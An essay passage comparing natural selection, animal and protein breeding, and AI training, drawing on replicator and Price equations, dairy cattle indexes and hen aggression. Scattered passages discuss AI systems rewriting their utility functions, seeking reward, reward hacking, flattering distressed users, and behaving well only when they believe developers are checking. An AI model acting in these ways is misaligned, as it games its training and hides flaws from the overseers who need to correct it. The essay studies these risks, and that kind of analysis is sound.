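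In this experiment, the written score outweighed the environment, perhaps partly because deaths never reduced the number of robots. A robot whose time ran out came back as an egg and received a new genome, so a short life only gave the old genome fewer chances to spread.

The 2014 experiments also show that a written score can depend on the rest of the population. When the team made robots faster if they specialised in one colour of puck, most populations almost stopped collecting one of the colours. To prevent this, the team made each egg give more credit for whichever colour was scarcer in the records of the genomes it had received. A robot's score then depended on what other robots were collecting, much as a tree's success depends on the height of its neighbours. With this change, populations kept collecting both colours unless the pressure to specialise was very strong.

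### Standards of one's own

The robots did not need the pucks their designers wanted. Some writers conclude that a system has its own standards only if its continued existence depends on what it does.

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, distinguishes designed and evolved intelligences by the source of their "utility functions". A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent tries to make that number high. People write the utility function of a designed system. Menezes thinks that an evolved organism's is implicit and amounts to the persistence of its kind, which feelings such as hunger, pain and loneliness help to bring about. He finds it harder to classify programs that evolve to solve set problems, because they persist only by doing what people want.

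Menezes argues that a sufficiently intelligent designed system would eventually stop doing anything. He imagines one that solves a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles. Its utility is 100 − *n* if it puts the tiles in order in *n* moves, and −*n* otherwise. The quickest solution takes two moves and gives a utility of 98. But if the system can rewrite its utility function, it can make the function return infinity however the tiles are arranged, and after that it has no reason to move them. Evolution would eliminate anything that became inert like this.

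Menezes uses the new function to judge whether the system should adopt it. By the original function, a system that spends one step on the rewrite and leaves the tiles out of order scores −1, which is much worse than 98. So his conclusion applies only to systems that pursue whatever number the function returns, not to systems whose goal is to put the tiles in order, and people might design either kind. His claim about evolved systems also needs more support. Evolution removes lineages that stop reproducing, but as Sotala argued about the moths, that doesn't make persistence anyone's goal.

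In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) ask where rewards come from when no engineer supplies them. Animals' rewards come from evolution, whose only basic requirement was that an organism survive long enough to reproduce. Organisms still evolved flight, vision and hearing, without a separate score for each.

Yet Hamidi and Deacon deny that evolution can explain what makes something an agent, because evolution can't begin until there are things that maintain and copy themselves. They base their explanation on metabolism instead. A living body constantly uses energy and materials to stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings, and it dies when it can no longer do so. They consider a self-sustaining body necessary for agency, though not enough to explain agency in humans.

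Hamidi and Deacon's test identifies a real difference, but it doesn't separate natural selection from written scores. Eating a poisonous berry is bad for a bird, whatever anyone else thinks of it, whereas the charity's network runs as before after mistaking snow for a wolf, and the mistake matters only to the charity. But Tierra's programs would fail the test too, even though Tierra has no written score. They do nothing to keep themselves going between copies, because the simulated computer stores and runs them.

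Keeping a body going is also a different standard from fitness. Many salmon die soon after they spawn, so they fail by the first standard. They still succeed if what counts is the persistence of their kind, as Menezes thinks.

### People also wrote the rules

One objection is that Tierra had a designer too. Ray set each program's processor time in proportion to its length raised to some power. Suppose one program has 80 instructions and another has 40. With a power of 1, both get the same time per instruction. With a power of 0, both get turns of equal length, so the shorter program can finish a copy in roughly half as many turns. With a power of 2, the longer program has the advantage. Ray could therefore favour short programs as deliberately as Sotala's breeder favoured light moths.

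An experiment by Soros and Stanley helps to separate the effect of human rules from the effect of interaction. They built a world called Chromaria, where each creature explores a coloured landscape and tries to settle. A creature may reproduce if its colours are close enough to those of the ground it has chosen, and creatures are not ranked against one another. Settled creatures become part of the landscape, so a creature with new colours creates a place for others to settle. In a control version, creatures couldn't sense one another, and their colours were matched only against the original landscape.

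Soros and Stanley ran each version ten times, for 50,000 reproductions a run, divided between two differently coloured worlds. The population spread into new places and colours in every standard run and in no control run. By one measure, the creatures' paths varied about 3.4 times as much as in the control in one world and 2.5 times as much in the other. This variety doesn't show that the creatures would have gone on becoming more complex. But both versions had the same human-written pass mark, and the difference in results came from whether the creatures could change one another's opportunities. That supports Toffoli's account of the trees more than it supports a general complaint about written objectives.

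A designed environment can still differ from a designed objective in how much its author has to decide. The charity's loss gives every network a score that doesn't depend on which other networks exist. Ray's rule about processor time favoured programs of a certain length, but whether a parasite did well depended on its neighbours. Many designs fall between the two, including Avida's merit score and the robots' changing credit for pucks. Taylor notes that every existing artificial system imposes at least some of its processes from outside. Even "novelty search", which selects individuals for being different instead of for being good at a task, needs a written measure of difference.

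Ray also had a purpose for Tierra. He wanted an explosion of new forms but got mostly shorter code and more parasites. He had not been misled by a score, because the programs that became common were the ones that copied themselves best among their neighbours. Avida's score can be misleading, because its designers use merit as a sign that a program can perform a computation, and a program might earn merit in some other way.

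## Both are one process run on different scores

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the best-known version of the argument from contraception in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument assumes only that both processes favour whatever scores well, without directly controlling what the resulting minds want. It doesn't require evolution to have a purpose, or training to produce as much novelty as evolution does in a forest.

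### The argument from contraception

Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves. Our ancestors knew nothing about genes, so they could not have tried to spread them. They had children because they wanted things like sex, food and company, and in their circumstances people with those desires left more descendants. People today know about genes, but hardly anyone aims to spread their own, and many people who enjoy sex use contraception.

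Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent is blind in the same way. It moves the weights in whatever direction improves the score, and many different motives could produce the same high scores during training. A system may therefore come to want something that merely accompanied a high score, and pursue it in unexpected ways once it has new options. Yudkowsky argued in an earlier essay that this could happen even with an exact, simple loss function, because training on a function doesn't by itself create a goal of minimising it.

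Sotala had replied to earlier versions of this argument that people limited their families by infanticide long before modern contraception. A commenter on his post called infanticide a poor substitute, since the mother has already gone through a taxing and dangerous pregnancy. The commenter preferred the example of sperm banks. A man who donated regularly could have hundreds of children with almost no effort or expense, yet very few men do this. Sotala answered that sperm banks didn't exist while humans were evolving, so evolution never selected for wanting to use them.

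That answer is correct, but it also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. They think that selection can shape desires only through situations that arise, and that an AI system will meet situations absent from its training.

### AlphaGo and the bacteria

Sotala's main objection was that evolution had no single objective for humans to depart from. The AI researcher Leo Gao, writing as leogao, concedes that "fitness is the objective" is sloppy shorthand but thinks the argument works without it. Leogao's example of improving opponents is AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against versions of itself. Early in training, a simple trick might beat weak opponents, so training would reinforce it. Once every version had learned to defend against it, the trick would stop earning reward.

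Sotala replied that AlphaGo was still being rewarded for winning. He thought the bacteria that gain and lose a toxin were more like a program whose trainers reward it for winning until it wins consistently, then for losing, and then for winning again. Leogao didn't see the difference, because which positions are good in Go also depends on the opponent, much as survival depends on the hazards in the environment.

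Leogao has the stronger argument here. Making a toxin is one of the bacteria's tactics, so it corresponds to the trick in Go, and leaving descendants corresponds to winning. But Sotala pointed out that AlphaGo's reward consistently pushed it towards winning positions, while evolution gave humans a mixture of motives, some only distantly connected with having children. Leogao doubts that AlphaGo acquired a general drive to win, and suspects it has a collection of habits for different situations. Sotala expects the same, but thinks the reward would still have shaped all those habits towards winning.

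leogao's argument depends instead on how abstract a system's drives are. A drive to breathe specifies almost exactly what to do, but curiosity, altruism and the fear of death specify so little that people have to work out how to act on them. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then people with the same drives mass-produced vaccines, set up international organisations and wiped out smallpox. Someone who knew only how humans had behaved before would not have predicted this. If an AI system has abstract drives, its behaviour could change just as suddenly, whether its training had one objective or many.

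Sotala thinks people in the distant past would have understood the campaign against smallpox and perhaps cheered it on. He suggests we would generally be happy if an AI system extended its drives to new circumstances in that way. But our ancestors would have cheered because they hated disease too. We might not cheer if an AI system applied a drive we don't share, however consistently it did so.

### Changing the data under a fixed cost

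Another reply to Sotala is that a changing environment is like a change in training data. If the wildlife charity's program were trained only on snowy photographs for a while and then only on summer ones, the same loss formula would push the weights one way and then another, and training could cycle. Reproductive success corresponds to the fixed formula, and soot on the trees corresponds to a new batch of photographs.

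A system's own behaviour can also change its data. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that each change to an agent's behaviour alters the situations it meets and the rewards it receives, so its training objective keeps shifting. Similarly, a tree that shades its neighbours changes the conditions they grow in.

But reproductive success is more like the amount of reward in training than like the charity's formula. The charity could have chosen a formula that favoured different networks on the same photographs, whereas whatever spreads by natural selection leaves more descendants under any conditions. Similarly, whatever training favoured would still earn more reward if AlphaGo's trainers switched from rewarding wins to rewarding losses. The environment therefore corresponds to the rule that determines the reward. The comparison works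 well with the terms matched this way, but it no longer shows that evolution's criterion is fixed.

Another of Sotala's commenters defends the same match, starting from training. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the program changes the weights to make an action more likely, and the reward multiplies the size of the change. The commenter concludes that reward measures the strength of an update and is not a target, much as Sotala says of fitness. If so, evolution and training are alike in that neither process contains a target, though the designers of the training have one and chose the reward because of it.

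### The replicator equation

In a simple case, the mathematics of selection and of training is identical. If the bacteria in the flask grow continuously instead of once a generation, the rule for their shares becomes the *replicator equation*:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ is its growth rate, and f̄ is the population's average growth rate. The left-hand side is the rate at which that share changes. A type spreads if it grows faster than the average and declines if it grows more slowly.

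Suppose an agent can press a left or a right lever, and it chooses the left one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a single weight. The levers pay rewards r_L and r_R, so the average reward is r̄ = p·r_L + (1 − p)·r_R. As θ rises, the average reward changes at the rate p(1 − p)(r_L − r_R).

Ordinary gradient training changes θ at that rate. However, the same change in θ has a large effect on p when p is near one half and very little effect when p is near 0 or 1. The *natural policy gradient* corrects for this by measuring a step by how much it changes the agent's probabilities. In this example, that means dividing the slope by p(1 − p), so θ changes at the rate r_L − r_R. Since p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as θ,

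dp/dt = p(1 − p)(r_L − r_R) = p(r_L − r̄).

The last step works because r_L − r̄ equals (1 − p)(r_L − r_R). The result is the replicator equation, with the probability of an action in place of a type's share and reward in place of growth rate. (I.e. the two match exactly if training takes very small steps and the learning rate is 1.)

Without the correction, the factor p(1 − p) appears twice, as a comment on *Price's equation for neural networks* also shows. This makes rare actions spread much more slowly. Suppose pressing the left lever gives a reward of 1, pressing the right lever gives 0, and the agent starts by pressing the left lever 1 per cent of the time. The natural gradient takes 4.6 units of time to raise this to 50 per cent, while the ordinary gradient takes about 108. Both methods eventually favour the left lever, but after 20 units of training they would produce very different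 agents.

The term in brackets also appears in language model training, where the program compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Growth is also proportional to p, the factor outside the brackets, so behaviour that is common at the start has an advantage, and behaviour with a probability of zero can never spread. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a simple model to study this "rich-get-richer" effect, as part of research into the traits models already have when heavy reinforcement learning begins.

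The equation also shows why Yudkowsky and Soares's worry is reasonable. If two motives lead to the same reward throughout training, the difference between their rewards is zero, so selection doesn't favor either one. Which one prevails then depends on the starting mix, chance, or how the network is built. A motive nobody wanted could therefore prevail, but equal reward doesn't make that likely. Language models begin reinforcement learning after training on human writing, so their starting mix is far from random.

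Real training is more complicated than this. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi point out that researchers who use replicator equations to study agents learning together often average away the randomness in exploration, in the environment and in the updates themselves. Biologists make a similar simplification when they leave out genetic drift. A network also uses the same weights for many behaviours, so reinforcing one can change the others.

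### The Price equation and its neural counterpart

Biologists can handle connected traits with an equation by George Price. It describes the average value of any trait, z, in a population:

Δz̄ = [Cov(f, z) + E(f·Δz)] / f̄

The first term in the brackets represents selection. It is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to be fitter. The second term represents transmission, meaning any tendency for offspring to differ from their parents, with each parent weighted by its fitness.

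Sotala's first breeder provides a check. Let z be 1 for a light allele and 0 for a dark one. Light alleles began at 60 per cent and had a fitness of 45, while dark ones had a fitness of 32.5, so the covariance between z and fitness is 0.6 × 0.4 × 12.5 = 3. The alleles don't change between parent and offspring, so the transmission term is zero. Dividing 3 by the average fitness of 40 gives 0.075, so the light share rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent, as before.

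*Price's equation for neural networks* derives a counterpart for gradient descent. Let z be any measurable property of a network, whether or not anyone is training for it. Then

dz/dt = −η ∇z·∇L.

The right-hand side is the sum, over all the weights, of each weight's effect on the property multiplied by its effect on the loss. The post calls this sum a "neural tangent covariance". For the charity's network, z could be the probability that it answers "wolf" when shown an empty field of snow. No training photograph shows an empty field, but strengthening the link between snow and wolves lowers the loss on the photographs of wolves, so z rises as well.

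In the post's example, an agent gets reward for approaching juice. The pressure to approach depends on how often the agent sees juice it could reach, and on how sensitive its behaviour is to changes in the weights. If it almost never approaches juice, that sensitivity is very low, so even a valuable habit spreads slowly at first.

The two formulas are closely related, even though a covariance usually needs many individuals and gradient descent alters only one network. In a population whose members are nearly identical, with small, independent differences in each gene, all with the same variance σ², fitness and the trait both change almost linearly, and Cov(f, z) is approximately σ²∇z·∇f. This is the neural formula with fitness in place of negative loss and genetic variance in place of the learning rate. (Dividing by average fitness changes only the speed.) A tightly clustered population therefore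 climbs the slope of fitness much as gradient descent goes down the slope of a loss. This is the best mathematical evidence that the two are one process, although the approximation is less accurate for populations that are spread out, because some of their members may be on quite different slopes.

*PRICE-RL*, a method for designing biological sequences, uses this correspondence by splitting every training update into Price's two terms. Selection shifts the program towards some of the sequences it already proposes, and transmission shifts it towards new ones. The balance between the two terms can also warn of reward hacking. In all 16 test runs with a deliberately poor proxy, this warning came before an alarm based on the proxy's variance, by an average of 18.6 rounds.

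*Value dynamics* applies the Price equation, and a related equation used by breeders, to changes in AI models' values over repeated training. With some noise added, its equations reproduce the direction, pace and spread of the changes the researchers observed. These results suggest the shared mathematics is useful for prediction, not just for redescribing training afterwards.

### What varied training should favour

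A general theory of selection should also predict which traits will spread in new kinds of training. In the December 2026 work from Apollo Research and its partners, Teun van der Weij and colleagues measure selection pressures with a method they call Trait Selection Decomposition, which they have checked on several models and training methods. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

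A rough calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose there is enough computing for 1,000 rounds of practice. A trick specific to one task can improve in all 1,000 rounds if that is the only task. If the rounds are split evenly among 100 tasks, each task's trick gets only 10, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards could still improve in every round. Ecologists have a similar reason to expect unpredictable habitats to favour animals that can eat many foods.

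*Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion, under certain conditions, in a separate toy model with equations much like the replicator equation. If thinking about reward improves scores on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do, enough different tasks will make it dominate, even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the number of tasks needed by roughly the same factor.

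The toy model sorts every attempt into "reward-seeking" or "not reward-seeking" and assumes that improving at one approach doesn't help with the other. The post warns against taking the model's details too seriously, and one reader objected that arithmetic carries over to many tasks without being a form of reward-seeking. So even if the prediction is right, varied training should also spread many useful general skills. The evidence that trained models seek reward is mixed, since vigji found no such effect in Olmo 3.

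### What the shared equations leave open

The replicator equation applies whether or not each type's growth rate is fixed. In a field of Sotala's bushes and trees, let p be the trees' share. In the simplest case, trees always grow at a rate of 12 and bushes at 10, so dp/dt = 2p(1 − p). If the trees also cast shade that lowers both rates by 6p, their advantage is still 2, so their share follows the same equation. But the average growth rate now falls as the trees spread, whereas without shade it rises.

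| Trees' share | Average growth rate without shade | Average growth rate with shade |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 11 | 8 |
| 100% | 12 | 6 |

Without shade, selection raises a score that anyone could have written down in advance. With shade, the trees take over just as quickly, but everything in the field ends up growing more slowly. Someone who saw only the changing shares couldn't tell the two cases apart.

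Training also includes both cases. The charity's network, like the bacteria in plentiful broth, has no rivals to affect its score. A Go program that plays against copies of itself is like the trees. Every win for one copy is a loss for another, so the average win rate stays at one half however good they all become. Whether the score is a fixed function therefore doesn't separate evolution from training in general.

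These equations don't settle whether a score can be mistaken, because they include reward only as a number and have no term for what the designers hoped it would measure. If the charity had labelled every badger as a fox, the same formula would describe how the network learned to repeat the error. The equations work equally well for a good score, a bad one, and the growth of bacteria, which nobody meant as a measure of anything. Systems that share an equation can still differ in other ways, as a weight on a spring and the current in a circuit do.

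### Learning within a lifetime

Even if selection and training follow the same equations, human history could still be a poor guide to AI. People often cite the rise of human civilisation as a precedent for a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in an AI system's abilities after which it no longer behaves well. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) objects that evolution did not train human minds directly. It changed genes, which built brains that then learned for decades from hunger, pain, pleasure and other evolved rewards.

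Pope attributes that rise to humans partly escaping an unusual bottleneck. For most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, but humans began to pass some of it on through culture. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the mix of genes once. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives, Pope calculates, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. AI training has no such bottleneck to remove, because gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce a model's behaviour and keeps the results.

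This also matters for contraception. A person's brain learns that sex is pleasant and that babies cry at night, but none of its billions of updates depends on how many descendants the person will have. Pope thinks that to repeat evolution's arrangement, developers would have to build a second learner inside the first, give it an objective that leaves out what people value, give it billions of times more optimisation than the first, and let it run unsupervised. He compares this to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers still have to worry about fuel tanks exploding, but they can learn almost nothing about that risk from this company.

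Researchers have tried two-level training on a far smaller scale. One method that Pope cites used 10 to 40 times more computing in its inner level than in its outer one, and later work achieved about the same performance with almost none of the inner computing. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is somewhat closer to evolution's arrangement, since an agent may take many steps and adapt as it goes before a single score changes its weights. But this falls far short of a billion updates, and the agent usually has no separate set of rewards to learn from before that score.

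Pope's objection greatly weakens the case for using birth rates to predict how far an AI system will depart from its training. A departure is still possible, since the charity's network learned to recognise snow with only one level of training. A person's own learning is a closer comparison, because the brain's rewards act directly on what the person learns to want. Even so, people don't always want what would reward them most. Many believe that heroin would give them more pleasure than anything they have ever done, and they take care never to try it.

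## The view that AI training is a kind of breeding

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with evolution in the wild, where nobody chose the surroundings or the winners. Another reply, from January 2026, is that training is more like selective breeding. Developers choose the text a model learns from, the tasks it practises and the behaviour they reward, much as a breeder chooses the living conditions and the parents. On this view, natural selection, breeding and training are broadly the same process, but in breeding and training people set the criterion and the conditions. Darwin made a similar comparison when he used breeding to explain natural selection.

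### From wolves to dogs

The main example in this reply is the dog, which people bred from wolves over roughly ten thousand years to live and work with humans. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and less of the stress hormone cortisol, and the sight of a human face makes them release oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many modern breeds rarely attack people unprompted, and most of the breeds that do were bred for aggression. Dogs should be judged by how well they suit the people who bred them, not by whether they care about inclusive genetic fitness. Similarly, whether an AI model behaves as its developers intended matters more than whether it wants as much reward as possible.

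The reply also gives reasons to expect training to work better than breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear and can only accept or reject whole animals, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in a useful direction. A dog's genes contain nothing like the concept of an ideal companion for humans, but a language model can describe that concept in detail, and training can connect it to the model's behaviour. Developers can also choose what to reward, while human brains come with fixed rewards, including some for cruelty and cheating that parents have to work against.

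The reply admits that a model can understand what its developers want without wanting it. For example, even a superintelligent dog might replace us with owners who loved it more and played with it more often. The reply also attributes some chatbots' agreement with distressed users' delusions to the training objective, since developers had trained these models to be enjoyable to talk to.

That last example weakens the claim that developers can reward whatever they like. They can write any formula, but it can only reward what they can measure, and users' enjoyment is much easier to measure than their wellbeing. Dog breeding is an easier case, because an owner can see directly whether a dog bites. Breeders of farm animals have relied more on written scores and have kept records of the results.

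### Milk and fertility in dairy cattle

In 1971, the US Department of Agriculture introduced its first economic index for dairy cattle, which estimated gross income from a cow's yields of milk and fat (VanRaden, 2004, *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit*). Farmers wanted profitable cows, so profit was the target and income from milk was the proxy. The index ignored the cost of feed. It also ignored the costs incurred when a cow is slow to become pregnant, which come from extra inseminations, pregnancy checks and badly timed milk production.

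In 1964 the average American Holstein dairy cow gave 6,309 kg of milk a year. By 2004 she gave 11,324 kg, but she also took about 30 days longer to conceive. Starting in 1964, the University of Minnesota kept one herd without any selection alongside a herd selected for milk. Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019) report in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* that both herds were managed the same way. The selected herd followed the national trends in milk and fertility, while neither changed in the unselected herd. Selection for milk, rather than changes in farming, must therefore have caused the decline in fertility.

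Ma and colleagues also compared the cows' DNA. Selection had affected about 40 per cent of the genome, and they found 198 genes with known roles in fertility in or near the affected regions. In those regions, variants that increased milk yield tended to reduce the pregnancy rate, and the link was stronger than in the genome as a whole. Breeders had unintentionally selected for lower fertility, just as the fox breeders had selected for floppy ears.

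This could hardly have happened to wild cattle. A wild cow that conceives late tends to leave fewer calves, so natural selection acts against late conception even if nobody has noticed it. On a dairy farm, people decide which bulls become fathers, and artificial insemination lets a popular bull have many daughters, however slowly those daughters conceive. Because breeders control reproduction, the written index they use can leave out fertility.

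Breeders took a long time to correct the index, partly because they lacked accurate genetic evaluations of fertility. *Identification of genes associated with reproductive function in dairy cattle* puts the heritability of the main fertility measures between 0.001 and 0.016, so inherited differences account for less than 2 per cent of the variation among cows. Breeders therefore need records from many daughters to detect that a bull passes on poor fertility. They had also believed that better management would make up for any genetic loss, which *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* describes as "in hindsight, not true". Other countries were quicker to select for traits other than milk. Sweden's national index included 12 traits by 1975.

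USDA added "daughter pregnancy rate" to its index in 2003. This is the percentage of cows ready for breeding that become pregnant in each 21-day period. A one-percentage-point increase means cows conceive about four days sooner. The table shows how the index has divided its weight among traits (USDA, 2026). "Productive life" measures how long a cow stays in the herd.

| Year | Milk, fat and protein | Productive life | Daughter pregnancy rate | Everything else |
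|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1994 | 74% | 20% | 0% | 6% |
| 2003 | 55% | 11% | 7% | 27% |
| 2010 | 35% | 22% | 11% | 32% |
| 2025 | 39% | 12% | 3% | 46% |

Holsteins' genetic merit for pregnancy rate fell by a percentage point during the 1990s. VanRaden expected it to rise by a point over the following decade if breeders used the new index. *Identification of genes associated with reproductive function in dairy cattle* confirms that it has since improved, partly because the index now includes fertility. But cows' actual pregnancy rates have risen more than their genetic merit, so *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* attributes part of the increase to better management, such as programmes for timing insemination. The breeders who trusted in management were partly right about what it could do, but it didn't stop the genetic decline.

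USDA now expects selection on the current index to lower daughter pregnancy rate again, by about 0.2 points a decade. That would delay conception by less than a day, and two newer measures of how often inseminations succeed should rise by more than two points each. A bull gains $6 in the index for each point he adds to his daughters' pregnancy rate and about $5 for each pound of fat he adds to their yield, so a little extra fat can outweigh a small loss of fertility. The index also counts some of the benefits of fertility elsewhere, through productive life. Unlike in 1971, USDA has estimated the loss in advance and valued it in dollars. It also publishes an index for farms that graze their cows and need all the calves born in one season, in which fertility is worth about two and a half times as much.

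An index with the right traits can still use the wrong prices, because the daughters of a bull chosen today will give milk several years from now. VanRaden quotes the geneticist Jay Lush, who wrote in 1960 that choosing animals by future prices with complete success would need "prophetic ability of a high order". In 2021 USDA assumed that butterfat would sell for $2.10 a pound, but the price averaged $2.88 over the next few years, while protein sold for less than expected.

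Better forecasts would bring the index closer to profit, but profit doesn't fully account for animal welfare. USDA acknowledges that "animal welfare may be a goal of society" and gives it no monetary value. Healthier cows score better because illness costs farmers money. Suffering that costs the farmer nothing doesn't change a cow's score, even when the index works as its designers intended.

### Hens that harm their neighbours

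Egg farmers want cages in which the hens survive and lay well. Using each hen's own egg count as an obvious proxy and breeding from the best layers can reduce the total number of eggs. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* points out that the most productive hens can also be the nastiest, pecking out other hens' feathers and sometimes killing and eating them.

Suppose ten hens share a cage, and each would lay 250 eggs a year if they were all peaceful. Being aggressive lets a hen lay 20 more eggs a year, but makes each of her nine cage-mates lay 5 fewer. In a mixed cage, every aggressive hen lays 25 more eggs than every peaceful one, so a breeder who picks the best layers will pick the aggressive hens. Once all ten hens are aggressive, each gains 20 eggs from her own aggression and loses 45 because of the other nine, so she lays 225.

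Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, give a general formula for an animal's total genetic effect:

total effect = A_D + (n − 1)A_S

Here A_D is the effect of the animal's genes on its own performance, A_S is their effect on each group-mate, and n is the group size. A breeder who counts only the aggressive hen's own eggs sees a gain of 20, but the total is 20 + 9 × (−5) = −25, which is what each hen loses when the whole cage becomes aggressive.

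Breeding hens for egg production could go wrong even when the eggs were counted correctly. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* explains that early selection theory assumed that animals didn't affect one another's performance, so it treated hens in a shared cage just like hens that lived alone. Geneticists later added a term for an animal's effect on others.

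William Muir tried a solution that didn't require estimating these effects. In an experiment that began in 1982, he housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each cage as a group. The aim was to increase both survival and egg production (Craig and Muir, 1996). Muir (1996) reports in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* that yearly mortality in the shared cages fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth. He kept a line of unselected hens in single cages, so they can't show how mortality in shared cages would have changed without selection. Still, such a large fall in four generations is strong evidence that the method worked.

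*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* compared two ways of breeding quail for higher body weight. The birds had limited access to the feeder, so they had to compete for food. In one line, the researchers considered only the effect of a bird's genes on its own weight. In the other, they also counted the effect on its group-mates. Over 23 rounds of selection, the second line gained about half a gram per round, while the first gained no weight and its mortality rose.

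The hens also suggest that an environment can cause the same trouble as a written score. If the hens in a mixed cage reproduced according to how many eggs they laid, the aggressive ones would spread without any breeder, just as Sotala's trees spread by shading their neighbours. Muir could prevent this because he could compare whole cages. Natural selection can also favour some groups over others, but here the breeder made sure that selection depended on the group's success.

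Ellen and colleagues note that his method of selecting whole groups works well only if the group-mates are closely related, and that choosing between families increases inbreeding. Breeders can instead watch the birds and select against pecking. In one experiment, this reduced pecking within three generations. But watching enough hens takes too long for a commercial breeding programme, and selecting against pecking doesn't account for inherited differences in how likely a hen is to be pecked.

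### Enzymes and the test that selects them

Chemists can also breed proteins, through *directed evolution*. They make many altered versions of a protein, often an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction), test each version, keep the best one or few, and repeat. A protein's fitness is its test result. Johnston, Fannjiang and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering*, contrast directed evolution with natural selection, where a protein spreads only if it helps a whole organism survive and reproduce.

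Protein engineers say, "You get what you screen for." Johnston and colleagues illustrate this with a test of how well a protein binds to another molecule. Cells have to produce the protein and chemists have to purify it before the test can measure binding, so the score also depends on how well the protein gets through those steps. Suppose one version binds 20 per cent better than the original, while another binds no better but cells make twice as much of it. If the test measures the total amount of binding in each sample, the second version will score higher.

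The engineers who run such tests know about the problem, and in this example they could fix it by measuring how much protein each sample contains and comparing equal amounts. Whether they should depends on what the protein is for. A company that plans to manufacture it in bulk may be glad to have a version that cells produce easily, but a researcher who needs the tightest possible binding has chosen the wrong one.

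Engineers may use imperfect tests because they are faster. Johnston and colleagues say that the fastest tests, based on fluorescence or binding, can measure hundreds of thousands of versions a month. Tests of enzyme activity often measure only hundreds. A team that wants a more active enzyme may therefore have to choose between testing a few hundred versions for activity and testing far more for a property that only tends to accompany it.

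### What made correction possible

Breeders found and at least partly corrected serious mistakes in both the cattle and the hens, so a bad objective needn't lead to lasting failure. But they needed evidence from outside the score. Milk records alone would never have shown that cows were taking longer to conceive, and comparison with an unselected herd in Minnesota showed that selection was the cause. It also helped that the farmers who chose the animals lost money on late pregnancies and dead hens.

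Slow generations limited the damage to the cattle. The 30-day delay built up over 40 years, at less than a day per year, which gave breeders time to respond but also made the problem easy to overlook. The USDA did not include fertility until 32 years after its first index. Today breeders can choose young animals by their DNA without waiting for their daughters' milk records. Cole reports in *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* (2025) that this has almost doubled the rate of genetic gain in protein yield for US Holstein bulls, and that the time between generations is now close to its biological minimum. Both a mistake in the index and its correction would now spread faster than in the 1970s.

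AI developers can work faster still, because they can test a new model as soon as they have trained it. If they find a fault, they can return to a saved copy, which is much harder to do with a national herd. But this only helps if their tests detect the fault before people start relying on the model. Quick tests could miss a problem like the one with the cows' fertility, which was small in each generation, wasn't included in the score, and didn't show up in the milk records.

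The cattle breeders could also still select genetic variants that had become rare. Selection had changed much of the Holstein genome, but Ma and colleagues found no case where it had completely replaced one variant with another.

People who control a breeding programme don't always use that control well. VanRaden says many breeders were slow to adopt the new health and fertility traits. They had also learned from judging contests to prefer bigger cows, although the extra feed for a big cow costs more than her extra beef is worth. Cows kept getting bigger through the 1990s, and in 2000 USDA began to count large size against them.

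Breeders of cattle and hens have not had to deal with animals that hide flaws in the breeding objective. A cow doesn't know what the index rewards, and she couldn't raise her pregnancy rate for an inspection if she did. The breeding view treats a model's understanding of its developers' wishes as an advantage over dogs, and it is one if training makes the model share those wishes. But a model that understood them and wanted something else could behave well whenever it thought its developers were checking, and they would then have trouble noticing that their objective needed correcting.

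## Does selection by an environment maximise anything, now or in the long run?

A dairy index gives every bull a number, so a breeder can rank any two bulls without knowing which others are alive. For many populations under natural selection, no similar ranking exists in which each new winner stands higher than the last. People who say that natural selection maximises fitness often imagine such a ranking, but whether one exists is partly a mathematical question.

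### Invasion fitness

*When Does Evolution Optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 1996) defines fitness with a thought experiment. A few individuals of type X enter an environment E, and we assume that they and their descendants never become common enough to affect it. Their average exponential growth rate over a very long time is the *invasion fitness* of X, written ρ(X, E). The type tends to spread if this rate is positive and dies out if it is negative.

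E includes everything outside an individual that affects its survival and breeding, such as the weather, the food supply and other members of its species. Residents, the types that are already common, therefore help to create E. A population of type Y eats its food and fills its space until it stops growing, and the resulting conditions are called E(Y). Y then neither grows nor shrinks in the long run, so its fitness, ρ(Y, E(Y)), is zero. A new type X can invade if ρ(X, E(Y)) is above zero. If X replaces Y, the conditions change to E(X), and X's fitness falls to zero too.

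Every settled resident has a fitness of zero, so selection can't be maximising residents' fitness. Metz and colleagues look instead for an *optimisation principle*. This is a function ψ(X) of the traits alone that selection always maximises, whichever traits are possible.

### Birds that compete for nest sites

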